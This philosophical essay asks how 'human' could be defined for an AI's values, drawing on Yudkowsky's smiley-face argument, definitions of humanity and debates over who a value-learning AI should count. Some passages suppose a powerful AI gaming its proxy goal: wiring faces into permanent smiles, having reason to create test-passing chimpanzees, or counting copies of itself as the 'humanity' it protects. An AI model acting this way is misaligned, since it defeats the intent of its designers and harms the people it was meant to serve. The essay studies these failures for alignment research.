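A test can correctly classify everything that exists and still fail on things made to pass it. In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained on "making humans smile" might acquire a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

He had in mind a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Hibbard replied indignantly to the smiley-face example. He wrote that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that a microscopic picture of a face would not fool it.

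*Magical Categories* argues that telling two things apart is much easier than deciding which things belong together. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. Later it encounters a fourth smile, a galaxy and a smiley face made of molecules. One rule that fits all the training examples counts the molecular face as a smile, and another that fits them equally well doesn't, so the result depends on how the machine generalises.

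The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are

2^(2^65,536)

ways to divide such images into smiles and everything else. Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. All their photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and all their photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

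Hibbard's confidence looks better now than it did in 2008. Chatbots trained on huge amounts of human writing will readily explain that a molecular drawing isn't a smiling person, and they usually interpret "human" the way people mean it. But Yudkowsky makes another argument that doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding anything. Suppose Hibbard taught it exactly which facial expressions people call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the training would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. These would be real smiles on real faces, but they would no longer be evidence of happiness, because happiness wouldn't be causing them.

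The engineer's genetic test has the same weakness. A person would almost never fail it by chance, but a laboratory could make a chimpanzee that passes. About 35 million DNA letters differ between chimpanzees and humans, and changing 300 of them in a chimpanzee embryo would be enough, leaving more than 99.99% of the differences in place. Nobody has a reason to make such an animal today, but people would if an AI gave votes or protection to whatever passed the test. An AI built to maximise the number of contented humans would itself have a reason to make them, since a chimpanzee is probably easier to keep contented than a person.

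Testing more positions would make the forgery more laborious, but the incentive would remain. A definition by descent does better because the altered animal's parents were chimpanzees, whatever its DNA looks like. An AI couldn't observe descent directly. It would have to rely on DNA, birth records and what people told it, and somebody could fake all of these. But if the AI found out about the laboratory, it could conclude from a definition by descent that the animal isn't human, and it would have a reason to recheck other cases that rest on the same kind of evidence. If being human consisted in passing the test, the animal would still be human after the discovery, and there would have been no forgery.

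Someone could exploit the descent rule as well. Because one human parent is enough, a laboratory could raise thousands of children from donated eggs and edit their genes in the hope that they would all want the same thing. The rule would correctly count those children as human. The fault would lie in any plan to add up people's wishes without considering how they came to have them. This would at least be slower than copying a program, which takes seconds, because children take years to grow up.

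### Cases that no one has met yet

Yudkowsky also mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman who lived for 15 years with severe brain damage while her family fought in court over her feeding tube. He argues that photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support would be murder. No one in ancient Greece lived on in her condition, so the questions her case raises did not affect how anyone labelled the living and the dead. A list of traits shared by people alive in 2026 has the same limitation, because it can't show which of those traits their descendants could lose and still be human.

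Philosophers who write about existential risk have had to consider such descendants because they need to say whose survival they are worried about. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and adds that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word "humanity" should include them. *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his reason, which is that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument, so if humans failed, that capacity to push the world towards what is right would vanish.

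Under Ord's wording, new agents count only if we give rise to them. The post compares this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". If people died out and another clever species later evolved on Earth, that species would fit Bostrom's phrase, but its fate wouldn't be part of humanity's future. "Giving rise to" is somewhat like parenthood, but broad enough to include building a machine.

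Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, goes further and removes the word "human" from her definition. She finds two faults with defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. First, our extinction is inevitable, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Second, the species itself isn't what matters. If our successors evolved until biologists counted them as a different species, she writes, that would not "in and of itself be cause for concern". Replacement by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe either, if the new beings are intelligent and sentient. In a footnote, she allows that even a takeover by AI that feels nothing need not be one, if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives. She therefore proposes "the premature extinction of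 Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" as the best definition in terms of extinction, then argues that catastrophes short of extinction should be covered too.

Greaves says she is judging from an impartial point of view, which gives no special weight to our own kind. From that point of view, her conclusion is hard to reject. But she and Ord are asking what it would be terrible for the world to lose, not which beings are human. Someone could agree with everything they say and still hold that the intelligent successors would replace humans rather than be human.

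Ord's definition of "humanity" would cause trouble if a designer used it in an AI's instructions. An AI that could respond to moral reasons would be a new kind of moral agent that we had given rise to, so it would belong to the "humanity" it was supposed to protect. It could then follow its instructions literally by looking after copies of itself. Ord didn't write the definition for that purpose, and it is sensible in a book about which risks to avoid.

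### Human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, resists the idea that our replacements would be us, but she also thinks humanity is more than the members of a species. She imagines three scenarios. In the first, only one man and one woman survive a catastrophe, with no hope of rebuilding the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, billions of people live on, all of them wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives each time, yet she thinks most people who worry about extinction would feel that humanity was over.

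If we define humanity by its achievements and abilities, machines could carry it on without us. Some writers welcome that conclusion. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that because artificial minds would live much better lives than people, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free up resources for them. She avoids his conclusion by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that bodies matter because we feel kinship with our own kind, so we care which species writes the symphonies even if it makes no difference to the universe.

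This definition expresses fairly well what many people would grieve for, but it would be a terrible condition for receiving an AI's help. If everyone were wretched, there would be no humanity left for the AI to protect, just when people needed protection most. The victims of the virus would also lose their protection by falling ill. Finneron-Burns was defining a collective, so she could answer that its members are still human beings after the collective has ended. An AI's instructions would have to make the same distinction, which "protect humanity" doesn't.

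### What kind of thing we are

Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that people who say AI threatens "us" need a conception of "us" broad enough to include some of our descendants and narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs. He thinks they have rarely supplied one, and that who counts as "us" depends on what kind of thing each of us is.

Animalism holds that you and I are biological organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. We exist as long as the organism does, and on one version of the theory we still exist after it dies, as a corpse. The rival psychological approach holds that we are minds or selves. Its supporters point out that machines can keep a body alive after all memory and consciousness have gone, and in that case the organism seems to have outlasted the person. They also appeal to imaginary brain transplants. If your brain and memories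 were moved into another body, many people would say that you had changed bodies.

Versions of the psychological approach differ over which mental states have to continue from one day to the next, and how much of them. Some focus on memory, while others focus on consciousness, moral character or the ability to see one's life as a story.

Sauchelli defines a property, H, to include our descendants. Every *Homo sapiens* has H, and so does any other kind of biological organism that is "properly related" to *Homo sapiens*. The relation may include culture as well as ancestry. He imagines that environmental damage changes our successors so much that biologists would rightly call them a new species, though they still speak some of our languages and appreciate our books. Many people would not say that we had gone extinct in this case.

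H excludes machines because it requires a biological organism. An animalist who adopts it can say that every takeover by non-biological AI threatens our existence. But suppose the only way to survive a ruined environment were to gradually replace our bodies with artificial parts, leaving little more than the upper brain. On this theory, we would go extinct even if the procedure went perfectly and the survivors later returned to ordinary bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk wouldn't consider this extinction.

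Those people would be more comfortable with the psychological approach. Some of them expect to survive as computer emulations, so they can't consistently hold that our survival depends on having H. But for them, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what consciousness requires, which is unsettled. If it requires living tissue, no ordinary computer program can be one of us. If it requires only the right pattern of processing, an AI with the right kind of mental life might be one of us, and we might not have died out in a future where only such AIs remained. The psychological approach also adds dangers that the usual lists leave out. If our survival depends on continuous memory, an event that wiped out everyone's memories would threaten our existence without killing anybody.

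Sauchelli doesn't choose between the theories, but he doubts that any present AI system is one of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He admits that H may look unsuitable as an account of our nature because it is open-ended and its parts are joined by "or". H depends mostly on the words "properly related", which he leaves vague. Like a definition by descent, it also has to start from a species that has already been identified.

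His argument also relies on an assumption, stated at the beginning, that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings. Without it, the psychological approach explains much less about humanity. The continuity of memories and plans connects a woman today with the same woman tomorrow but not with her neighbour, so it can't be what makes them both human. An AI with a mind like hers might be the same sort of thing as she is, in that both are minds, without being a human, just as an intelligent alien might.

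The recursive rule of descent meets both of Sauchelli's demands without relying on a theory of the mind. It counts altered descendants as human and excludes programs, even emulations. But it has no condition under which a lineage stops being human, so an organism with an unbroken line of human ancestors would count as human in a million years even if it had no more mental life than a sponge. That would be an odd use of the word, but the mistake would lead an AI to waste some effort, whereas setting a minimum standard might lead it to abandon people.

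### Six cases

The accounts can be compared on six test cases, some of them imaginary, including these four. The adult without language can think and plan but never learned to speak or sign. The alien evolved on another planet and has all our typical traits but shares no ancestors with us. The altered descendant lives thousands of years from now and comes from an unbroken line of human parents, but its genes and body are very different from ours. The AI is a program that can hold a conversation about anything.

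"No answer" means that the account either takes for granted which beings are human, as Machery's does, or concerns humanity as a whole and doesn't sort individuals. "Unclear" means that the account's conditions apply but don't settle the case. Hull belongs in the row for species as lineages, and his 1978 argument that a species is tied to a particular place and time rules out the alien. For Sauchelli's two theories, the question is whether a being is one of "us". He doesn't discuss the baby, but if we are minds, a baby who never has a mind can't be one of us.

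| Account | Baby without a cerebrum | Adult without language | Neanderthal | Alien with our typical traits | Much-altered descendant | Conversing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational animal, meaning able to reason now | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | If it can reason | No, not an animal |
| What is normal for a being's kind | No answer | No answer | No answer | Not because of its traits | No answer | No, not alive |
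| Nussbaum's lower threshold | No | Probably | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Devitt's partly intrinsic essence | If she has the essence | If she has the essence | Unclear | No | If it keeps the essence | No |
| Enough of the typical traits | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | If it keeps enough | Depends on the list |
| Boyd's property cluster | Very probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
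| Nomological, causal essence and trait cluster accounts | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Species as a lineage | Yes | Yes | If the same species as us | No | Unless a new species has split off | No |
| Descent from the people of 1900 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Animalism, widened by H | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | If still an organism and properly related | No |
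| Psychological approach | No | Yes | Probably | Probably | If its mind is enough like ours | If a program can have the right kind of mind |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No answer | No answer | No answer | No | Unclear | No |
| Ord's "humanity" | No answer | No answer | No answer | No | If it is a moral agent | If it is a moral agent |

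## Whether being counted has to rest on a shared nature

Many people who defend a shared human nature think that equal rights depend on it. Hull ended *On Human Nature* by asking why people have to be essentially the same to have human rights, and wrote that he would remain suspicious of claims about human nature until someone answered. According to *Revisiting Hull's Hullabaloo on the Question of Human Nature*, he also held that human nature would have no ethical significance even if it existed.

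If rights rest on a trait, such as the ability to reason, then evidence that some group has less of it becomes a reason to give that group fewer rights. Thomas Jefferson rejected that inference in 1809. The French priest Henri Grégoire had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers, and Jefferson, who had suggested in print that Black people were less intelligent, replied that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's greater understanding didn't make him other people's master. Jefferson held more than a hundred people in slavery when he wrote this, so having the right view of where rights come from evidently doesn't ensure that someone will respect them.

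### Humans called abnormal

Hull, with history in mind, complained that many people still took white heterosexual men to be the normal humans and thought everyone else had only a partial share in human nature. Aristotle described the female as a sort of deformed male. In the eighteenth century the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach taught that the first humans were white and that the other races "degenerated" from them, although he also defended the abilities of Africans against writers who disparaged them. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

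These writers and doctors treated women, Africans or gay people as imperfect examples of human beings, without denying that they were human. Thompson's rule about the three-legged cat has the same form. A defender of species norms can fairly reply that Aristotle applied the rule to a false description, since women aren't failed men. But the people who wrote the descriptions usually belonged to the group they described as normal, and the people they described as defective had little chance to correct them.

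*The Politics of Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, 2016) argues that people use the everyday idea of human nature to decide who is "us" and who is "them", and that this is one of the idea's important political functions. Elsewhere Kronfeldner distinguishes categorical dehumanisation, which is regarding someone as not human, from graded dehumanisation, which is regarding someone as less human. Either form can occur in what people think, what they say or how they treat others.

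Most of the examples above grade people, which a rule of descent can't do, because someone either has a human parent or doesn't. The rule can still be misapplied if people lie or make mistakes about ancestry. In the nineteenth century the American doctor Josiah Nott defended slavery by claiming that the human races had separate origins. Geneticists can now show that he was wrong, whereas no measurement could settle whether one group has a fuller share of human nature than another.

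A correct definition would not have prevented most of the cruelty, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dehumanisation discusses a "paradox of dehumanization", in which propagandists who call people vermin also enjoy humiliating them and accuse them of treachery, which vermin can't commit. The philosopher Kate Manne argues that people often do terrible things to others they fully recognise as human. Kronfeldner's third level, how people treat someone, is therefore the one to check in an AI. If its builders left a people out of the extrapolation base, the AI would treat them as if they weren't human, whatever the builders believed.

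### Arguing for inclusion from what people share

People have also appealed to a shared human nature to defend those who were excluded. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the peoples of the Americas were truly human and that nobody might enslave them. At Valladolid in 1550, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda applied Aristotle's idea of natural slaves to them. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas opposed him and wrote at length about their cities, laws and crafts to show that they reasoned as well as Europeans did. From 1787 British campaigners against the slave trade used a picture of a kneeling African man with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?"

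Ng (2021), in *Humanism*, defends humanism as an "evolving demand for universal human emancipation". She thinks it supplies the background that lets people recognise dehumanisation. She also thinks it supplies a framework for understanding struggles against dehumanisation, which she finds missing in the work of Manne and the philosopher David Livingstone Smith. Her argument is persuasive about what victims of dehumanisation need to be able to say. To explain what is wrong with keeping a woman illiterate and shut indoors, a critic has to know something about what people need.

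But the campaigners' slogan, "a man and a brother", is a claim about membership, and it would be just as true of an African who was unusually unintelligent. Las Casas instead accepted Sepúlveda's test and showed that Native Americans passed it. That was good tactics, since Sepúlveda's facts were wrong, but a baby without a cerebrum would still have failed the test.

Shared traits also help explain why slavery harms people, but they don't determine whom it wrongs. Most people can feel pain, which is one reason whipping them is wrong. A few people are born unable to feel it, and nobody thinks they have a weaker claim to be free. So a reasonable answer to Hull's question is that people needn't be essentially the same to have the same rights, but anyone who wants to respect those rights has to know what people are generally like and how a particular person differs.

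The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came close to this answer in 1948. An earlier version of the first article described human beings as "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". The drafters removed "by nature" but kept the claim about reason and conscience, which isn't true of newborns. In the next article, though, they gave the rights to "everyone". The French philosopher Jacques Maritain used to tell of an earlier meeting where people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition, they said, that nobody asked them why.

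Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recommends something similar for AI. Because people hold many reasonable and conflicting beliefs about what matters, he thinks the task is to find fair principles they can endorse despite their differences, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. If that works for deciding what an AI should do, it might also work for deciding whom it should consult.

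### A line around the living

Yudkowsky's CEV, the plan for an AI to do what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer, starts from everyone alive and includes no account of human nature. He defends this starting point mostly with an argument about rivalry. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared ruining the future, and he asked what he could usefully tell them. They would ignore advice to adopt his values. If they advised him, they would tell him to consult the whole world, "being unable to advise me to include only Islam". Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the advice he would give them. He also warned readers that if they told him who should control the AI, he would first delete their own names from the answer.

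This argument supports counting everyone who might quarrel over the AI, without any claim about what they have in common. Nobody in the story speaks up for hens or uncontacted tribes, so counting them needs separate reasons.

Arbital's central idea about whom to count is that "the people who are still alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Competing groups who can't agree on a moral theory could settle on counting living people in the same way.

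Arbital gives three replies to someone who wants to include all mammals among those whose wishes the AI extrapolates. First, she might be mistaken about mammals. If she isn't, the extrapolated wishes of humans will lead the AI to look after them anyway, whereas including them at the start could make a mistake permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might want something horrible, such as to rule over other animals. Third, it would be unfair to give her view an advantage over the views of people who don't care about animals. She can use her share of influence to protect them, and if most people are merely indifferent, a small group that cares strongly could prevail.

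As Arbital concedes, the first two replies would also let the builders consult nobody but themselves, since the builders might be mistaken about including the rest of humanity, and strangers might want something horrible. The case for the line therefore depends on fairness among those who could support the project or turn against it, which other mammals can't do.

The dead can't object to being left out. Arbital admits that their wishes would be less alien than those of any other excluded group, and that some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project. But the living can add the physicist Leo Szilard if they want to consult him, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

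By that standard, the builders could also ignore small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't rebuke them. Arbital includes both groups for four other reasons. The table applies these reasons, and the one used against mammals, to two people Arbital includes and two beings it leaves out.

| Reason to include | Small child | Member of an uncontacted tribe | Dead person | Pet dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
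| Could oppose the project | No | No | No | No |
| Ignoring them seems unkind | Yes | Yes | Less so | Opinions differ |
| Will be there in the future | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relatives might take offence | Yes | No, they haven't heard of AI either | Sometimes | The owner might |
| Keeps the line simple | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only simplicity clearly separates the child from the dog. Arbital's reasons show that "all living humans" is an easy line to see and defend, but not that being human matters in itself. An easy line may be all that a political agreement needs, just as two countries can put their border at a river without believing that the river has any moral importance.

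### Rival lines

The obvious way to decide who counts, and for how much, differs from person to person. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would count every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point. He adds that equal weights are an odd way to avoid conflict with researchers, investors and regulators, since nearly all of them would lose influence.

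He is right that Carol's proposal is closer to how the world works. No global institution gives each person an equal say. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. But Alice's line is easier to defend in public than Carol's, because poor people have no reason to accept Carol's. Carol disagrees with Alice only about how much each person counts, while Bob, Dennis and Evelyn disagree with Alice about who counts at all.

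Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of who gets counted "standing". He argues that whenever an AI takes its ethics from people's combined views, its designers must settle standing beforehand, because any vote on who may vote already needs voters. His example is that women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In Switzerland, men refused by two to one in 1959 and agreed by a similar margin in 1971. Swiss women could at least campaign in the meantime, which animals such as hens cannot do.

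Baum discusses many groups that the designers would have to decide whether to count. Most democracies exclude children from voting, but about a quarter of all people are under 15. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and people tend to discount distant events, so an AI that consulted only the living might let them use up what later people will need. Robots that manage livestock might treat animals as badly as factory farms do now if they learned their values from humans alone. If they also learned from the animals, they might treat the animals better or, in the extreme case, conclude that they should release them.

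Designers might also be tempted to exclude murderers and other antisocial people. Baum warns that they would first have to define "antisocial", and that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time. Arbital includes a similar exclusion as a fallback. If the people who contributed to the project find the result of consulting everybody intolerable, the AI tries again without any extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's wishes if given unchecked power. This excludes people for what idealised versions of them would do, not for lacking a human nature. It also gives the contributors a veto that other people don't have.

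### Beings with no say in whether they are added

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, sides with Bob. He would include all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences, and any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. In reply to people who trust humans to look after animals, he compares Yudkowsky's plan to an AI that consulted only the chief executive of the company that built it, or only men. The chief executive might turn out to be generous after enough reflection, and men might decide to count women equally. Hardly anyone would accept either arrangement when an AI could consult everyone, because the people left out would depend on the goodwill of those included. Moret thinks animals and future digital minds would be in the same position, and that factory farming is a reason to expect less goodwill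 towards them.

Arbital's answer would be that women would object to a plan that consulted only men, and that the line is meant to prevent the resulting conflict. Moret replies that Arbital includes powerless humans who couldn't object, so the ability to object can't be what matters. He also points out that builders in an earlier century who went by what most people found acceptable would have left out many powerless humans. This is his best argument, and it is a serious problem for Schelling points in general, because in 1800 many Americans would have found a line around free white men obvious.

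His own line is much harder to draw. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or more than two million for each person, and many biologists wouldn't rule out that ants feel something. If ants counted equally, the AI would mainly serve ants. If they counted for less, the designers would have to decide how much less, which requires a theory of minds that nobody has. Drawing the line around living people leaves that problem for someone better informed to solve later.

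Moret notes that an AI trying to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of digital minds that were very easy to please. He would therefore have the AI consult only the beings that exist when it acts, and add new ones as they appear. That removes its incentive to create such minds, but a company could still copy a sentient program in bulk before the AI started.

He doesn't claim that builders should try his proposal. An AI meant to value digital minds might create many of them and, through some error, fail to notice that they were suffering. People who prefer a line around humans might also fight the proposal so hard that animals ended up worse off. The second worry is close to Arbital's own case for the human line.

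Some of the disagreement disappears if the AI can protect beings without consulting them, as parents protect a baby. Gabriel asks whether only living people's interests count, or also those of people not yet born, other animals and other sentient life. He notes that an AI guided by present people's preferences would consider later generations only as far as present people care about them, and that this concern probably weakens for more distant generations. He would rather base concern for future people on the view that they have value in themselves. He also suggests that an AI's actions might need limits based on sentient beings' interests or basic rights, even when people want it to exceed them.

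Yudkowsky refused to write such limits in at the start. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that a programmer who imposed his own list on humanity would be taking over the world. Wrongly including a limit and wrongly leaving one out are both real risks, but they aren't equally bad. People would lose very little if the builders wrongly forbade the AI to torture animals, but the animals could lose a great deal if the builders wrongly left that rule out and the people consulted didn't care.

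Counting only living people also gives some people a reason to kill. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines someone who wants an AI to adopt his values and murders everyone who disagrees. An AI that follows the combined values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the murderer's values. Baum adds that past genocides have already skewed the combined values in this way, since Indigenous peoples' values would count for more if fewer of them had died. Arbital's remark about Szilard is much less comfortable when applied to these victims. The designers could reduce the incentive to kill by fixing the list of people as of a date before anyone knew that it would matter, and by consulting models of anyone murdered since.

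### What "people now alive" takes for granted

Defining "human" so that it covers living people requires very few assumptions about human nature. A starting population and the rule of descent are enough to include nearly all of them, without identifying what a baby without a cerebrum shares with everyone else.

But the line depends on when someone counts as alive. Most countries accept that a person whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead, even if machines keep the heart beating. Some religious communities disagree, and in New Jersey doctors may declare death only by heart and lung function if declaring brain death would violate the patient's religious beliefs. The people in cryonic storage whom Arbital would include are already legally dead.

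"People" is harder to define than "alive". Kronfeldner and colleagues mention the criticism that Western writers on human nature overlook cultures that don't restrict personhood to humans. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, after a long campaign by Māori who regard it as an ancestor. A definition of "people" that includes only humans would exclude the river and conflict with the views of some of those humans.

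Replacing "people" with "humans" doesn't settle when a life begins to count either. An embryo in a laboratory freezer is a living organism with human parents, so it is human by the rule of descent, but it has no mind for Yudkowsky's procedure to consult. A foetus at 30 weeks is a harder case, because a baby born at 30 weeks has much the same brain. Almost 100 million pregnancies are under way at any moment, far more than the number of people on life support or in cryonic storage.

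The two sides in that dispute agree that the unborn have human parents, so no definition of the species will settle it. If the designers draw the line at birth, a girl born the day after the AI makes its list will have to wait for the people already on it to add her. Yudkowsky's chimpanzees would have to wait too, but the girl will probably have parents on the list.
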